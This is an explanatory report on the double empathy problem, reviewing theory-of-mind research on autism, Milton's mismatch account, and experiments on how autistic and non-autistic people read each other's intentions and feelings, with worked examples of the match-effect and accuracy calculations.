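# The double empathy problem: how autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, and what this suggests about people and AI

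## From a missing theory of mind to a two-sided problem

The double empathy problem is the idea that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual and comes from a mismatch between them. Damian Milton, an autistic researcher now at the University of Kent, introduced the term to the academic literature in 2012. He was arguing against the view, held by many psychologists since the mid-1980s, that the trouble comes from the autistic person's impaired social understanding. The central question in this dispute applies to minds in general: how far does predicting another person depend on resembling them?

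Autism is a lifelong condition of brain development that affects social interaction, communication and behaviour. About 1 person in 127 had autism in 2021, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Autism* (2025). Some autistic people live independently and others need lifelong care, so a finding about one group may not hold for another. Researchers use "neurotype" to mean a broad kind of cognitive make-up. This report compares two neurotypes, autistic and non-autistic, and many authors call the second "neurotypical". "Empathy" in this debate mostly means understanding what is going on in someone else's mind, which is separate from caring about it.

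### The Sally-Anne test and the deficit account

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants, intends or feels. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith tested it in *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?* (1985) with a scene about a false belief. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. To answer "in the basket", the child has to go by what Sally believes rather than where the marble is. Two further questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the start, check that the child followed the story.

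The three researchers gave the test to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down syndrome and 27 typically developing children of about four. All the children got the check questions right. Of the typically developing children, 23 of the 27 (85%) passed the question about Sally, as did 12 of the 14 with Down syndrome (86%). Only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%) passed, although their average mental age was higher than that of either comparison group.

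Autistic children may have struggled with the question about Sally simply because the reasoning is hard. In 1990, Debbie Zaitchik devised a control for this, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes. Sally photographs the object in its first place, Anne moves it, and the child predicts where it will be in the picture. The reasoning is much the same, but it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Autistic children tended to do well on photograph stories, which defenders of the 1985 reading took as good evidence that the difficulty was with minds in particular.

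This work led to the deficit account, the view that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from impaired social understanding in the autistic person. In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix separates a strong version of this view, in which autistic people lack a theory of mind, from a weak version, in which they often have difficulty with it.

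The strong version had a problem from the start, since a fifth of the autistic children in the original study passed. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) collects much more evidence against it. Children with specific language impairment also fail false-belief tasks, and so do many deaf and blind children. Language seems to be a large part of the explanation, since vocabulary predicts scores better than diagnosis does in studies that compare autistic and non-autistic participants. Several later teams found no group difference on the 1985 task. On Strange Stories, a harder test in which people explain what story characters mean, the early studies found a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations, but more than a dozen direct replications found a gap of about 0.23, with an interval that includes zero. The tests are also only weakly related to one another. Across 27 samples,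 scores on Strange Stories correlated at only 0.089 with those on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people judge a mental state from a photograph of someone's eyes.

The weak version has better support. In *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, Baron-Cohen, Radecki and colleagues (2026) reply to LaCroix that many meta-analyses, drawing on more than 40 years of studies, point to a difference on average. Leslie and Frith are among the co-signatories, and "degrees of disability" is a much more modest claim than a missing theory of mind. LaCroix thinks that even this claim rests on flawed tests, and pooling many studies does not remove a flaw they share. Still, a rival account now has to address the average difference on the existing tests. Those tests measure how well autistic people read others, but not how well others read autistic people.

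### Milton's argument

According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026), Milton began using the phrase "double empathy problem" in a parent group, reasoning that communication is a two-way process. *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012) then made the case in five pages, drawing on sociology and autistic people's reports rather than an experiment.

Milton starts from the claim that people create social meaning together as they interact. He rejects the assumption, common among psychologists who measure "social insight", that a definite set of norms exists in advance for a person to pick up or miss. On his account, the participants construct the subtext of a situation, so a misunderstanding arises from their interaction, and it makes little sense to score one of them for it.

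According to Milton, non-autistic people empathise by assuming they understand someone else's motives and states of mind. If the two people have a similar outlook, a wrong assumption is easy to correct. When the other person is autistic, he writes, such empathy is "often wildly inaccurate", and the autistic person may well find it invasive, especially if the empathiser ignores protests that the reading is wrong. Milton offers this as an observation, and much of the later experimental work tests whether it is true.

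He defines the double empathy problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which grows as their outlooks diverge. "Disjuncture in reciprocity" means that the give-and-take between them fails. The problem is double because both people experience it.

Autistic and non-autistic people experience this misunderstanding differently, though. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition use the term "natural attitude" for the everyday confidence that the world is as one takes it to be. Encounters that upset this confidence are unusual for non-autistic people but routine, and often traumatic, for autistic people. Milton adds that a non-autistic person can easily restore their confidence by labelling the other person as disordered, though this does nothing for the person labelled.

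An autistic person has to learn the majority's ways to get by, and may start masking, which means hiding autistic behaviour, with effort, to fit in. A non-autistic person has no comparable reason to learn how autistic people think, unless someone close to them is autistic. Milton suggests that many autistic people therefore understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, so he does not claim that the two groups are equally bad at reading each other.

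One of the two forerunners Milton names is Jim Sinclair's *Don't Mourn for Us* (1993), the outline of a talk addressed mainly to parents. Sinclair, an autistic activist, told them that a child who doesn't respond as expected can still relate to people. In Sinclair's account, the parents assume "a shared understanding of signals and meanings" that the child does not have, much as if they were speaking to the child in a foreign language. Sinclair complains that autistic people who manage to function in society do the translating all their lives and then hear that they cannot relate.

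The other is the philosopher Ian Hacking. *Autistic autobiography and hermeneutical injustice* (Dinishak, 2021) examines his 2009 essay on autistic autobiography in detail. Hacking starts from the idea that we usually just see that a friend is sad, or that someone is about to hand us a drink, and rarely have to deduce it. He thought this direct seeing fails in both directions between autistic and non-autistic people. In his account, autistic children do not see that someone is in a bad mood, and most people cannot see what severely autistic people feel or want, or even what they are doing.

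The philosopher Victoria McGeer turned Hacking's point into an argument against the deficit account. If the only fault lay in autistic people's mind-reading faculty, non-autistic people, whose faculty works, should read autistic people without special difficulty. McGeer held that misreading instead goes both ways. Cull (2014), in *Can the 'Theory of Mind' Hypothesis Survive*, objected that McGeer had cited no study in which non-autistic people fail in this way, and that theorising alone could not settle the question. That objection seems right, but showing failure on both sides would not be enough to settle it either.

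### Readers, targets and the match effect

Misunderstanding could run both ways even without a mismatch between neurotypes. Autistic people might be somewhat worse than others at reading anybody, and their faces and voices might also reveal less, making them hard for everybody to read, including other autistic people. To distinguish this from what Milton describes, an experimenter needs to test both neurotypes as readers, who judge another person's mind, and as targets, whose minds are judged, which gives four combinations.

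| | Autistic target | Non-autistic target |
|---|---|---|
| **Autistic reader** | autistic reading autistic | autistic reading non-autistic |
| **Non-autistic reader** | non-autistic reading autistic | non-autistic reading non-autistic |

Three things can make the cells differ. With a reader effect, one group of readers is less accurate whoever the target is. With a target effect, one group of targets is harder to read whoever the reader is. With a match effect, readers are more accurate with targets of their own neurotype than with the other. The deficit account leads one to expect a reader effect, with autistic readers behind. Mismatch leads one to expect a match effect, and its size is:

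match effect = (autistic reading autistic + non-autistic reading non-autistic − autistic reading non-autistic − non-autistic reading autistic) / 2

Here are some invented scores, in per cent correct.

| Pattern | Autistic reads autistic | Non-autistic reads non-autistic | Autistic reads non-autistic | Non-autistic reads autistic | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mismatch | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 15 |
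| Autistic readers less accurate | 55 | 70 | 55 | 70 | 0 |
| Autistic targets harder to read | 55 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 0 |
| Both of these disadvantages | 40 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

For pure mismatch the sum is (70 + 70 − 55 − 55) / 2 = 15. For a pure reader effect it is (55 + 70 − 55 − 70) / 2 = 0, because the weaker readers lower one own-group score and one cross-reading by the same amount. A pure target effect cancels in the same way, giving (55 + 70 − 70 − 55) / 2 = 0.

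A study with only non-autistic readers covers half of the design, their accuracy with non-autistic targets and with autistic ones. These figures are 70 and 55 both under pure mismatch and if autistic targets are simply harder to read, so the results can't distinguish the two explanations. A study with only non-autistic targets has the corresponding problem, since pure mismatch and less accurate autistic readers both give 70 for non-autistic readers and 55 for autistic ones. The last row of the table is the hardest to distinguish from pure mismatch, because the two differ only in how accurately autistic people read each other, which is 40 in the last row and 70 under pure mismatch.

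The double empathy account therefore depends heavily on how well autistic people understand each other, which Milton's 2012 paper says very little about. Chown (2014), in *More on the ontological status of autism and double empathy*, summarised the ideas of Milton and Luke Beardon in three claims, one of which is that autistic people can empathise with each other about as well as non-autistic people can with their own peers. Chown traced that claim to Beardon and doubted that autistic people understand each other so well, because they spend far less time with their own peers than non-autistic people do. Milton, Gurbuz and Lopez (2022), in *The 'Double Empathy Problem'*, likewise deny that autistic people will automatically connect with one another. How much Milton's wording commits him to is still disputed, but if sharing a neurotype gave people no advantage in understanding each other, "mismatch"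 would explain little.

His suggestion that autistic people read the majority better than the majority reads them does not change the match effect. If the pure mismatch row had autistic readers scoring 65 on non-autistic targets and non-autistic readers scoring 45 on autistic targets, instead of 55 each, the match effect would still be 15. The inequality would appear as a reader effect in favour of autistic readers and a target effect that makes autistic targets harder to read.

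Psychologists who study emotion across cultures have used this kind of design for years. In *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Emotion Recognition*, Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues had American, Indian and Japanese participants judge faces from all three countries, to separate overall differences between groups from effects of who is reading whom. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) pooled many studies in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* and found that people read emotion more accurately in members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. They also found that majorities judge minorities less accurately than minorities judge majorities, which is close to what Milton would later say about autism.

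That own-group advantage has not always held up. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) showed Dutch and Chinese video clips to 1,500 Dutch and Chinese viewers and found mainly reader and target effects. Dutch viewers beat Chinese viewers by 5.3 percentage points on posed Dutch expressions and by about 2 points on posed Chinese ones. The formula gives a match effect of (5.3 − 2) / 2, a little under 2 points, even though Chinese viewers had no advantage with Chinese faces. The match effect can therefore be positive even when one group reads both groups better, so we need all four cells to tell whether each group reads its own members best.

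Even a clean match effect would not explain why similarity helps. People might use their own minds as a model, which works when the other person's mind is similar, or they might simply have met more people of that kind. Elfenbein and Ambady found a smaller own-group advantage between cultures with more contact, which suggests that familiarity explains part of the advantage. For autistic people, the two explanations predict different results, because most of the people they meet are non-autistic. Chown imagines a society that is 99% autistic and suspects that its few non-autistic members would be no better at reading one another than autistic people are in ours. Although this can't be tested, it is a useful reminder that autistic participants in laboratory studies have had a lifetime of practice reading non-autistic people and comparatively little reading one another.

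Empathic accuracy is how closely a reader's account of a target's feelings or thoughts agrees with the target's own report, which is the usual standard for accuracy. Other experimenters let people talk to each other and measure rapport, meaning how easy, enjoyable and friendly the interaction feels to them. They compare matched pairs, in which both people have the same neurotype, with mixed pairs. In a conversation each person is both reader and target, so a mixed pair involves an autistic person reading a non-autistic person and the reverse. A low score for that pair therefore does not show which of the two misread the other.

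## Reading intentions from moving triangles

People readily see intentions in simple moving shapes. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed this in 1944 with a film of geometric figures, and psychologists later based the animations task on it. In the best-known version, two triangles without faces or voices act out a short scene, and the viewer explains what is going on between them from their movement alone. In one clip, a large triangle plays a mother coaxing her child to go outside. The small triangle resists, the large one nudges it towards the door, and in the end they play together.

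Autistic viewers tend to describe these clips less aptly than non-autistic viewers do, and researchers usually took this as a sign of impaired theory of mind. But a non-autistic artist designed the clips, and the task included none made by autistic people. Autistic viewers could therefore score lower because they have trouble reading intentions in general, or because they have trouble reading the intentions of someone non-autistic.

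### Clips by autistic animators

In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) had autistic people make clips as well. Sixteen autistic and 15 non-autistic adults used magnets to move two card triangles around a table top. Each person made clips of about 30 seconds showing coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising. Around nine months later, 22 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ watched 48 of the clips, six from each group for each of the four words. Some viewers had made clips themselves, but nobody saw their own.

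After each clip, the readers rated from 1 to 50 how well each of the four words fitted it. The score was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other three. If someone gave a mocking clip 30 for mocking and 10, 15 and 20 for the other words, the score was 30 − 15 = 15. A score of zero means the reader rated the intended word no higher than the average of the other three.

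Non-autistic readers scored about 8.4 on average with non-autistic clips and 5.5 with autistic ones. Autistic readers scored about 5.9 and 5.4. These four figures are inferred from the published means and confidence intervals. They give a match effect of (5.4 + 8.4 − 5.9 − 5.5) / 2 = 1.2 points, on a scale that runs up to 49. The statistical support for this effect is weak, since chance alone would produce a result this strong in nearly 5% of such studies (p = 0.048). The target effect was clearer, with readers as a whole scoring 7.1 with non-autistic clips and 5.5 with autistic ones (p = 0.007). Autistic readers scored about 1.3 points lower overall, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.155).

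If mismatch alone explained the scores, autistic people reading each other should have scored about 8.4, the same as non-autistic people reading each other. If matching had no effect, they should have scored about 5.9 + 5.5 − 8.4 = 3.0. They actually scored 5.4, roughly halfway between the two. Autistic readers did better with autistic clips than two separate disadvantages would predict, but they had no advantage with their own group.

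The supplement to *Interaction Takes Two* breaks the scores down by word, and only "surprising" shows a gap between the two sets of clips. Readers averaged 6.2 on the non-autistic "surprising" clips and −1.2 on the autistic ones, where the negative score means they rated the wrong words slightly higher than the right one. This 7.4-point gap on one of four words adds about 1.8 points to the average gap, enough to account for the whole target effect. The effect therefore depends on 12 short clips, and other animators might have made "surprising" clips that were easier to read.

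The autistic animators understood the words. Before making each clip, animators in both groups described aloud how they would show the word, and 24 other non-autistic adults rated a selection of these descriptions in the same way as the clips. Autistic people's descriptions scored 22.4 and non-autistic people's 20.9, a difference well within chance. The problem with "surprising" therefore arose when the autistic animators turned their plans into moving triangles.

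### How similar movement might help

Edey and colleagues looked for the cause in jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Suppose two triangles start from rest and both reach 30 millimetres per second after three seconds. The first triangle's speed, measured every second, is 0, 10, 20 and 30. It gains 10 each second, so its acceleration is constant and its jerk is zero. The second triangle's speed is 0, 20, 10 and 30. Its acceleration goes from +20 to −10 and back to +20, changing by 30 each time, so its jerk averages 30 millimetres per second cubed in size. The second triangle lurches, although both have the same average acceleration.

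The autistic animators' clips had more jerk, but average speed and acceleration did not reliably differ between the groups. *The role of human movement kinematics in internal state inference* (Edey, 2017) reports the jerk for each word. For "surprising", it was 6.0 in the autistic group and 4.8 in the non-autistic group, and for "mocking", it was 7.1 and 5.7.

Edey's thesis also explains how such a difference could cause misreading. People typically move faster and more jerkily when they are angry. Over the years, they learn to link these movements with the anger they feel while making them, so when they see somebody else move this way, they conclude that the person is angry. An autistic person whose ordinary movements are jerky may move like this when calm, so a non-autistic observer sees anger that isn't there. The autistic person, in turn, misses a non-autistic person's anger because the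 jerky movement looks ordinary to them.

Another of Edey's experiments provides some evidence for the link itself. Non-autistic adults judged the emotions of walking figures made of points of light. The faster the adults themselves walked, the less intense they found the anger of fast figures compared with the sadness of slow ones. They seemed to judge what was normal by their own pace.

The mechanism doesn't fully explain the triangle results, though. The difference in jerk was about the same for all four words, but the difference in scores appeared only for "surprising", so average jerk can't be the whole explanation. Autistic readers also should have done best with autistic clips, but they didn't. Edey and colleagues suggest that autistic people may move too differently from one another to benefit. The thesis supports this to some extent, since jerk varied more among autistic animators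 for every word. Edey and colleagues also suggest that autistic people may learn to read both kinds of movement because they spend their lives among non-autistic people. That could explain why autistic readers scored about the same with both sets of clips, but not why they scored only 5.9 with the non-autistic clips when non-autistic readers scored 8.4.

A more direct test compares each reader's own movements with those in the clip. Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, did this with members of the general public. They collected animations from 51 people, then had 37 others rate a selection and make their own. Readers were more accurate when the jerk in a clip was close to the jerk in their own animation of the same word. This effect was small, and for clips of mental states, the clip's own jerk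 mattered more. Accuracy on those clips fell by about 0.4 points for a standard increase in the difference in jerk between reader and clip, and by about 1.0 for a standard increase in the clip's own jerk.

### A second test in Britain and Japan

Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, repeated the four-way design in two countries. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses before analysing the results. The 97 participants were 25 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults in Britain, and 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic in Japan. Each participant moved two triangles on a touchscreen to show three interactions that involve acting on another's mind (arguing, surprising and teasing) and three that involve only actions (following, searching and dancing). An average of 3.4 months later,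 each participant rated 144 clips from 0 to 100 on each of the six words. The score was again the rating for the right word minus the average for the others.

The table gives approximate scores for clips showing mental states, with readers and animators from the same country. The 2025 scores are derived from the study's published estimates. The two studies used different scales, so only the pattern within each row can be compared between them.

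| Study | Autistic reads autistic | Non-autistic reads non-autistic | Autistic reads non-autistic | Non-autistic reads autistic | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 2025, Britain | 10.2 | 22.6 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 2025, Japan | 35.3 | 32.1 | 38.4 | 32.3 | −1.6 |

In Britain, non-autistic readers again did worse with autistic clips, by about 7 points. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value given the model, ran from 15.6 points worse to 1.4 points better. When the team added the action clips, the estimated gap grew to 8.6 points and the interval no longer included zero. Schuster and colleagues count this as a replication of the 2016 finding, and it does replicate non-autistic readers' difficulty with autistic clips.

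The match effect is much less certain. Its interval runs from about −2 to 5, so the British data are compatible with no match effect. Autistic readers also scored about 4 points lower with autistic clips than with non-autistic ones, though this difference could be zero. The British row looks most like the pattern in which autistic people are both somewhat less accurate readers and somewhat harder to read. Autistic people reading each other scored 10, compared with the roughly 7 expected with no match effect and 23 expected under pure mismatch.

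In Japan, none of the three effects was clear. Non-autistic readers did equally well with both sets of clips. The estimated match effect was slightly negative, and its interval again included zero.

In Britain, non-autistic readers had about as much trouble with autistic people's clips of following, searching and dancing as with their clips of teasing. These action clips are a control, like the photograph stories for the Sally-Anne test, so the difficulty was not specific to minds. A large meta-analysis that Schuster and colleagues cite found that autistic readers also scored lower on the older clips without mental content, though by a slightly smaller margin than on those with it. The movement account can explain this, since people could learn what following looks like from their own movements too. But then the experiment is about recognising what a movement depicts, and concluding that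 people misread minds would need separate evidence. Schuster and colleagues write that they cannot be sure the differences concern mental states.

### Did similar movers read each other better?

Schuster and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the average jerk in a clip with the jerk in the reader's own animation of the same word. In Britain, accuracy on clips of mental states fell by about 2 points for each standard unit of difference in jerk, and this pattern did not clearly differ between autistic and non-autistic readers. This is weak evidence that similarity helps, because the interval only just excluded zero (−3.96 to −0.03) and the statistical model started from the expectation of an effect like the one in the team's earlier work. An exploratory analysis found the clearest sign of a benefit in action clips by autistic animators, though a mechanism for reading minds would be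 expected to matter more for clips of mental states. In Japan, the same method with the same starting expectation gave an estimate of almost exactly zero.

Autistic people's movements were not jerkier on average in either country, contrary to the 2016 result. In Britain, though not in Japan, jerk varied more among the autistic animators than among the non-autistic ones. Schuster and colleagues suggest that the most unusual British clips were hard for both groups of readers and produced the gap. If so, the target effect comes from people who move unlike almost everyone, including other autistic people. Two people who move alike could still find each other easier to read, but a shared diagnosis would be a poor guide to whether they move alike.

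Evidence from faces is also mixed. *Mismatching Expressions* (Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. Autistic participants showed anger more with the mouth and less with the eyebrows, and their smiles were less exaggerated and did not reach the eyes. There was no general difference in jerk. It was higher around the mouth when autistic participants posed anger silently, but the groups did not differ when they posed emotions while speaking. So the two groups do express emotion differently, as the mechanism requires. But people's own expressions predicted how well they recognised emotion in others only in the non-autistic group, where those whose spoken expressions were more consistent in jerk did better.

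Expectations can also change how people see the same movement. *Predictive Perception in Autism* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Plymouth, reports that non-autistic participants perceived identical movements differently when they learned that the actor was autistic, while autistic participants' perception stayed the same. The triangle clips show no face or body, which makes them a fairly clean test of movement but leaves out this source of misunderstanding.

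### Neurotype or culture?

If being autistic were enough to make someone's movements hard for non-autistic people to read, the British gap should also have appeared in Japan. The estimated gap for non-autistic readers in Japan was close to zero, but its interval ran from 8.6 points worse with autistic clips to 9.2 points better. That range includes the British estimate of 7 points worse, so the Japanese data do not firmly rule out a similar gap. With about 25 people in each group, the two countries may differ less than the averages suggest.

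Schuster and colleagues offer several explanations for a real difference. One is that Japanese autistic participants may have masked their autism by copying the movements they expected non-autistic people to make. Stigma around autism is reportedly higher in Japan, which would give them a reason to mask, but earlier surveys found that Japanese autistic adults report less masking than those in many Western countries. Another is that autistic and non-autistic people in Japan are more alike to begin with. Non-autistic people there score higher on questionnaires of autistic traits than those in Britain, and Japanese culture relies more on explicit rules and routines, which many autistic people prefer. But it also requires much unspoken understanding and conformity, which many autistic people find hard.

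The third explanation is that the task measures something different in Japan. Japanese autistic readers scored about 8 points higher than British non-autistic readers on clips of mental states, and nearly 14 higher than British autistic readers. Yet the Japanese autistic participants were receiving regular clinical care because of persistent difficulties with social communication. Their high scores may come from familiarity with anime and with the many mascots and humanised objects in Japanese daily life, which would give them practice in seeing a triangle as a character. This possibility seems to me the most damaging to this line of research, because if high scores in Japan are weak evidence of everyday social understanding, it is hard to see why low scores in Britain would be much stronger evidence of a lack of it.

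British autistic readers were about 8 points more accurate with clips by Japanese autistic animators than with clips by British autistic animators. This is hard to explain by shared neurotype or shared culture, because both groups of animators were autistic and the readers shared a culture only with the British group. The Japanese clips were apparently easier to read.

Together, these findings count against the simple claim that neurotype itself causes the mismatch. They are still consistent with a weaker claim, that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other where they have come to express themselves differently, and that how much their expression differs depends partly on culture. This fits Milton's definition, which refers to "differently disposed" people and not to diagnoses. But testing the weaker claim requires a measure of how differently two people are disposed that does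 not depend on whether they misread each other. Otherwise, any null result can be explained by saying that the two people were similarly disposed. Similarity in jerk was a candidate for such a measure, but it did poorly.

How the task defines accuracy is a limitation in both countries. An answer was correct if it matched the word the experimenter had given the animator, but the animators were not actually mocking or surprising anybody. Someone might read people well and still not share an animator's idea of how one triangle should mock another. Studies of empathic accuracy with real people avoid this problem.

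## Judging the thoughts and feelings of a real person

Unlike a moving triangle, a relative has feelings that others can judge rightly or wrongly, and can report them. Heasman and Gillespie (2017), in *Perspective-taking is two-sided*, looked for misunderstandings in 22 pairs of relatives. One person in each pair had Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis that clinicians now treat as part of autism, or was waiting for an assessment. The other, a parent in all but one case, helped to care for them and had no autism diagnosis.

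Everyone rated themselves, then their relative, from 0 to 5 on 12 everyday skills, including small talk, handling criticism and thinking about the consequences of one's actions. Finally, they predicted how their relative had rated them. Comparing this prediction with the relative's actual rating shows how well each person knew the other's view.

| | Rating of self | Rating expected from the relative | Rating the relative gave |
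|---|---|---|---|
| **Autistic participants** | 2.75 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| **Family members** | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.87 |

On average, both sides predicted almost perfectly. The autistic participants rated their own skills higher than their families did, and they knew their families rated them lower. On individual topics, the autistic participants misjudged their relatives' view by a statistically significant amount on one (adapting routines), and the relatives misjudged theirs on two (handling criticism and consequences). With 12 tests per group at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 such results per group, so we can't tell from one result against two which group predicts worse.

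Good averages can hide bad predictions, though. If one mother expects a 1 and gets a 4, while another expects a 4 and gets a 1, their average error is zero. One woman in the study expected her autistic relative to give her a 1 for thinking about consequences, because he "only thinks about himself really". He gave her a 4, and described how she makes sure people understand her the way she wants them to.

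The interviews were more lopsided than the ratings. Three-quarters of the family members at some point described their autistic relative as completely unable to reflect or to imagine another mind, while no autistic participant said this of a family member. Autistic participants were also more likely than family members to say that they caused misunderstandings (62% against 40%). Heasman and Gillespie conclude that families often overestimate how self-centred their autistic relatives are. They suspect that the diagnosis contributes, because people accept it as a ready explanation and stop looking for others.

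This is decent evidence that misunderstanding can come from the non-autistic side. But the study had no pairs of two autistic or two non-autistic relatives, so it can't show whether such pairs understand each other better than mixed pairs do. Parents of non-autistic 21-year-olds may well underestimate their children too.

### Do people think they read their own kind better?

Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023), in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, surveyed 139 autistic and 209 non-autistic adults online. Participants rated eight statements about their ability to read people, such as whether they can tell when someone is lying, once for autistic people and once for non-autistic people. They then rated reworded versions about how well each group reads them.

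Non-autistic and autistic participants both believed that they read their own group better than the other, by 0.69 and 0.54 standard deviations respectively. They also believed that their own group read them better, by 0.98 and 0.48 standard deviations. Autistic participants rated their own mindreading lower overall, at 14.0 out of 32 against 16.9 for non-autistic participants. They rated their ability to read autistic people slightly higher than non-autistic participants rated theirs, by 0.20 standard deviations, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

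These differences are fairly large and fit the pattern Milton's account predicts, but they only show what people believe about labelled groups. Sheppard and colleagues told participants who had little experience with a group to answer based on how they imagined such interactions, so some of the answers may be stereotypes. To test whether people actually read their own group better, experimenters need an independent way of knowing what the person being judged is thinking or feeling.

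### Guessing what has just happened to someone

One way to study this is to control what happens to the person being judged, called the target. In *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism*, Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016) filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic males aged 13 to 21, who thought they had come to pose facial expressions. The camera was already running when they walked in. The researcher then told them a joke, kept them waiting while she texted, described a string of mishaps from her day, or paid them three compliments. Each event happened to five targets from each group.

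Thirty non-autistic people watched the researcher act out the four events. They then saw 40 silent clips of the targets' reactions, each about seven seconds long, and judged which event had caused each reaction. Nobody told them that some of the targets were autistic, and none of the thirty guessed.

A reader who always says "joke" will get every joke right, so the team adjusted the scores for readers who favour one answer. For each event, they squared the number of correct answers and divided by the product of the number of clips of that event and the number of times the reader chose it. A reader who recognises 4 of 5 joke clips but says "joke" 8 times gets 16 / (5 × 8) = 0.4, while one who recognises 4 and says "joke" only 5 times gets 16 / (5 × 5) = 0.64.

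Readers did better with non-autistic targets for three of the four events. The gaps were large, at 0.87 standard deviations for waiting, 1.14 for compliments and 1.56 for the story of mishaps. There was no clear difference for the joke.

The autistic targets' reactions to the waiting and the mishaps were harder to interpret, even though 20 other people rated them about as expressive as the non-autistic targets' reactions. The autistic targets were rated clearly less expressive only when receiving compliments, so less expressive faces seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. A further 20 people simply described the clips, and they speculated somewhat more about what the autistic targets were thinking or feeling, perhaps because their reactions were more ambiguous.

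All of these readers were non-autistic, so the result could be a target effect or half of a match effect. Pillai, Sheppard and colleagues (2014), in *Using other minds as a window onto the world*, had already used the same task with non-autistic targets and found that autistic readers were less accurate than non-autistic ones. Neither experiment had autistic people reading each other, so we can't tell from them whether the cause is a mismatch between reader and target or two independent disadvantages. Sheppard and colleagues favoured two disadvantages, writing that autistic people start out worse at understanding others and are then also misread by them. Being misread may harm autistic people socially, since Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, found that people like harder-to-read targets less.

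Sheppard and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if it named the event, but the same event may not produce the same feeling in everyone. If an autistic teenager doesn't mind waiting while someone texts, a viewer who sees that he is content and rules out "waiting" has read him correctly but gets no credit. The researchers acknowledge this and point to an earlier experiment in which Faso, Sasson and Pinkham brought out emotions by playing people their own stories of emotional events. Viewers in that experiment identified the autistic people's expressions more accurately than the non-autistic people's.

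*How accurately can other people infer your thoughts* raises the different objection that readers might connect a reaction directly with an event without considering the target's mind. Someone could learn that a certain grimace follows bad jokes without knowing how it feels to hear one.

### How empathic accuracy works

Empathic accuracy studies compare an observer's judgments of a person's thoughts or feelings with that person's own report. In the most common version, a person tells a true story from their life on camera, then watches the recording and moves a slider to show how negative or positive they felt at each moment. An observer watches the same recording and moves a slider to show how they think the storyteller felt. The score is the correlation between the two series of ratings.

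Here is an invented story with five moments. Both people's ratings average 4.

| Moment | Target's rating | Reader's rating | Target minus 4 | Reader minus 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 8. The squared differences from the average add up to 10 for the target and 10 for the reader, so the correlation is 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means the reader tends to see improvement when the target felt worse.

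The correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the reader's ratings. If this reader had given one point less at every moment, the score would still be 0.8, although the reader would think the target was unhappier throughout. Researchers therefore often add a second measure, in which target and reader each rate 12 emotions from 0 to 8 at the end. If the target reports 6 for sadness and the reader says 4, the reader is 2 off and gets 6 points out of 8. Researchers then convert the points for all 12 emotions to a score from 0 to 100. Even a reader who answers 4 for everything scores at least 50, because no answer can be more than 4 off.

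Both measures use the target's own report as the correct answer. This is more defensible than relying on the experimenter's idea of what the target should feel, but it depends on targets knowing what they feel, and about half of autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. If a storyteller misreports a feeling that a reader saw correctly, the reader loses points and the storyteller looks hard to read.

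### Tracking feelings through a story

In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed 81 people from the general population clips of two autistic and two non-autistic narrators recalling events that were neutral or involved anger, fear, happiness or sadness. The participants, who did not know which narrators were autistic, continuously rated how strong each narrator's emotion was.

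Readers tracked the emotions of autistic narrators well, though slightly less well than those of non-autistic narrators when the story was happy or sad. Their scores for sadness were 0.86 with autistic narrators and 0.91 with non-autistic ones, and for happiness 0.78 and 0.87. There was no clear difference for anger, fear or neutral events, and readers were equally good at naming the emotion in both groups.

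Cheang and colleagues regard this as support for the double empathy problem, while acknowledging that they tested only one side of it. They did not ask readers whether they were autistic, but gave them a questionnaire about autistic traits. If resemblance helped, readers with many such traits should have had a relative advantage with the autistic narrators, and they did not. This is weak evidence against a match effect, because even the high-trait readers averaged 28.9 out of 50 on the questionnaire, and autistic people average about 35.

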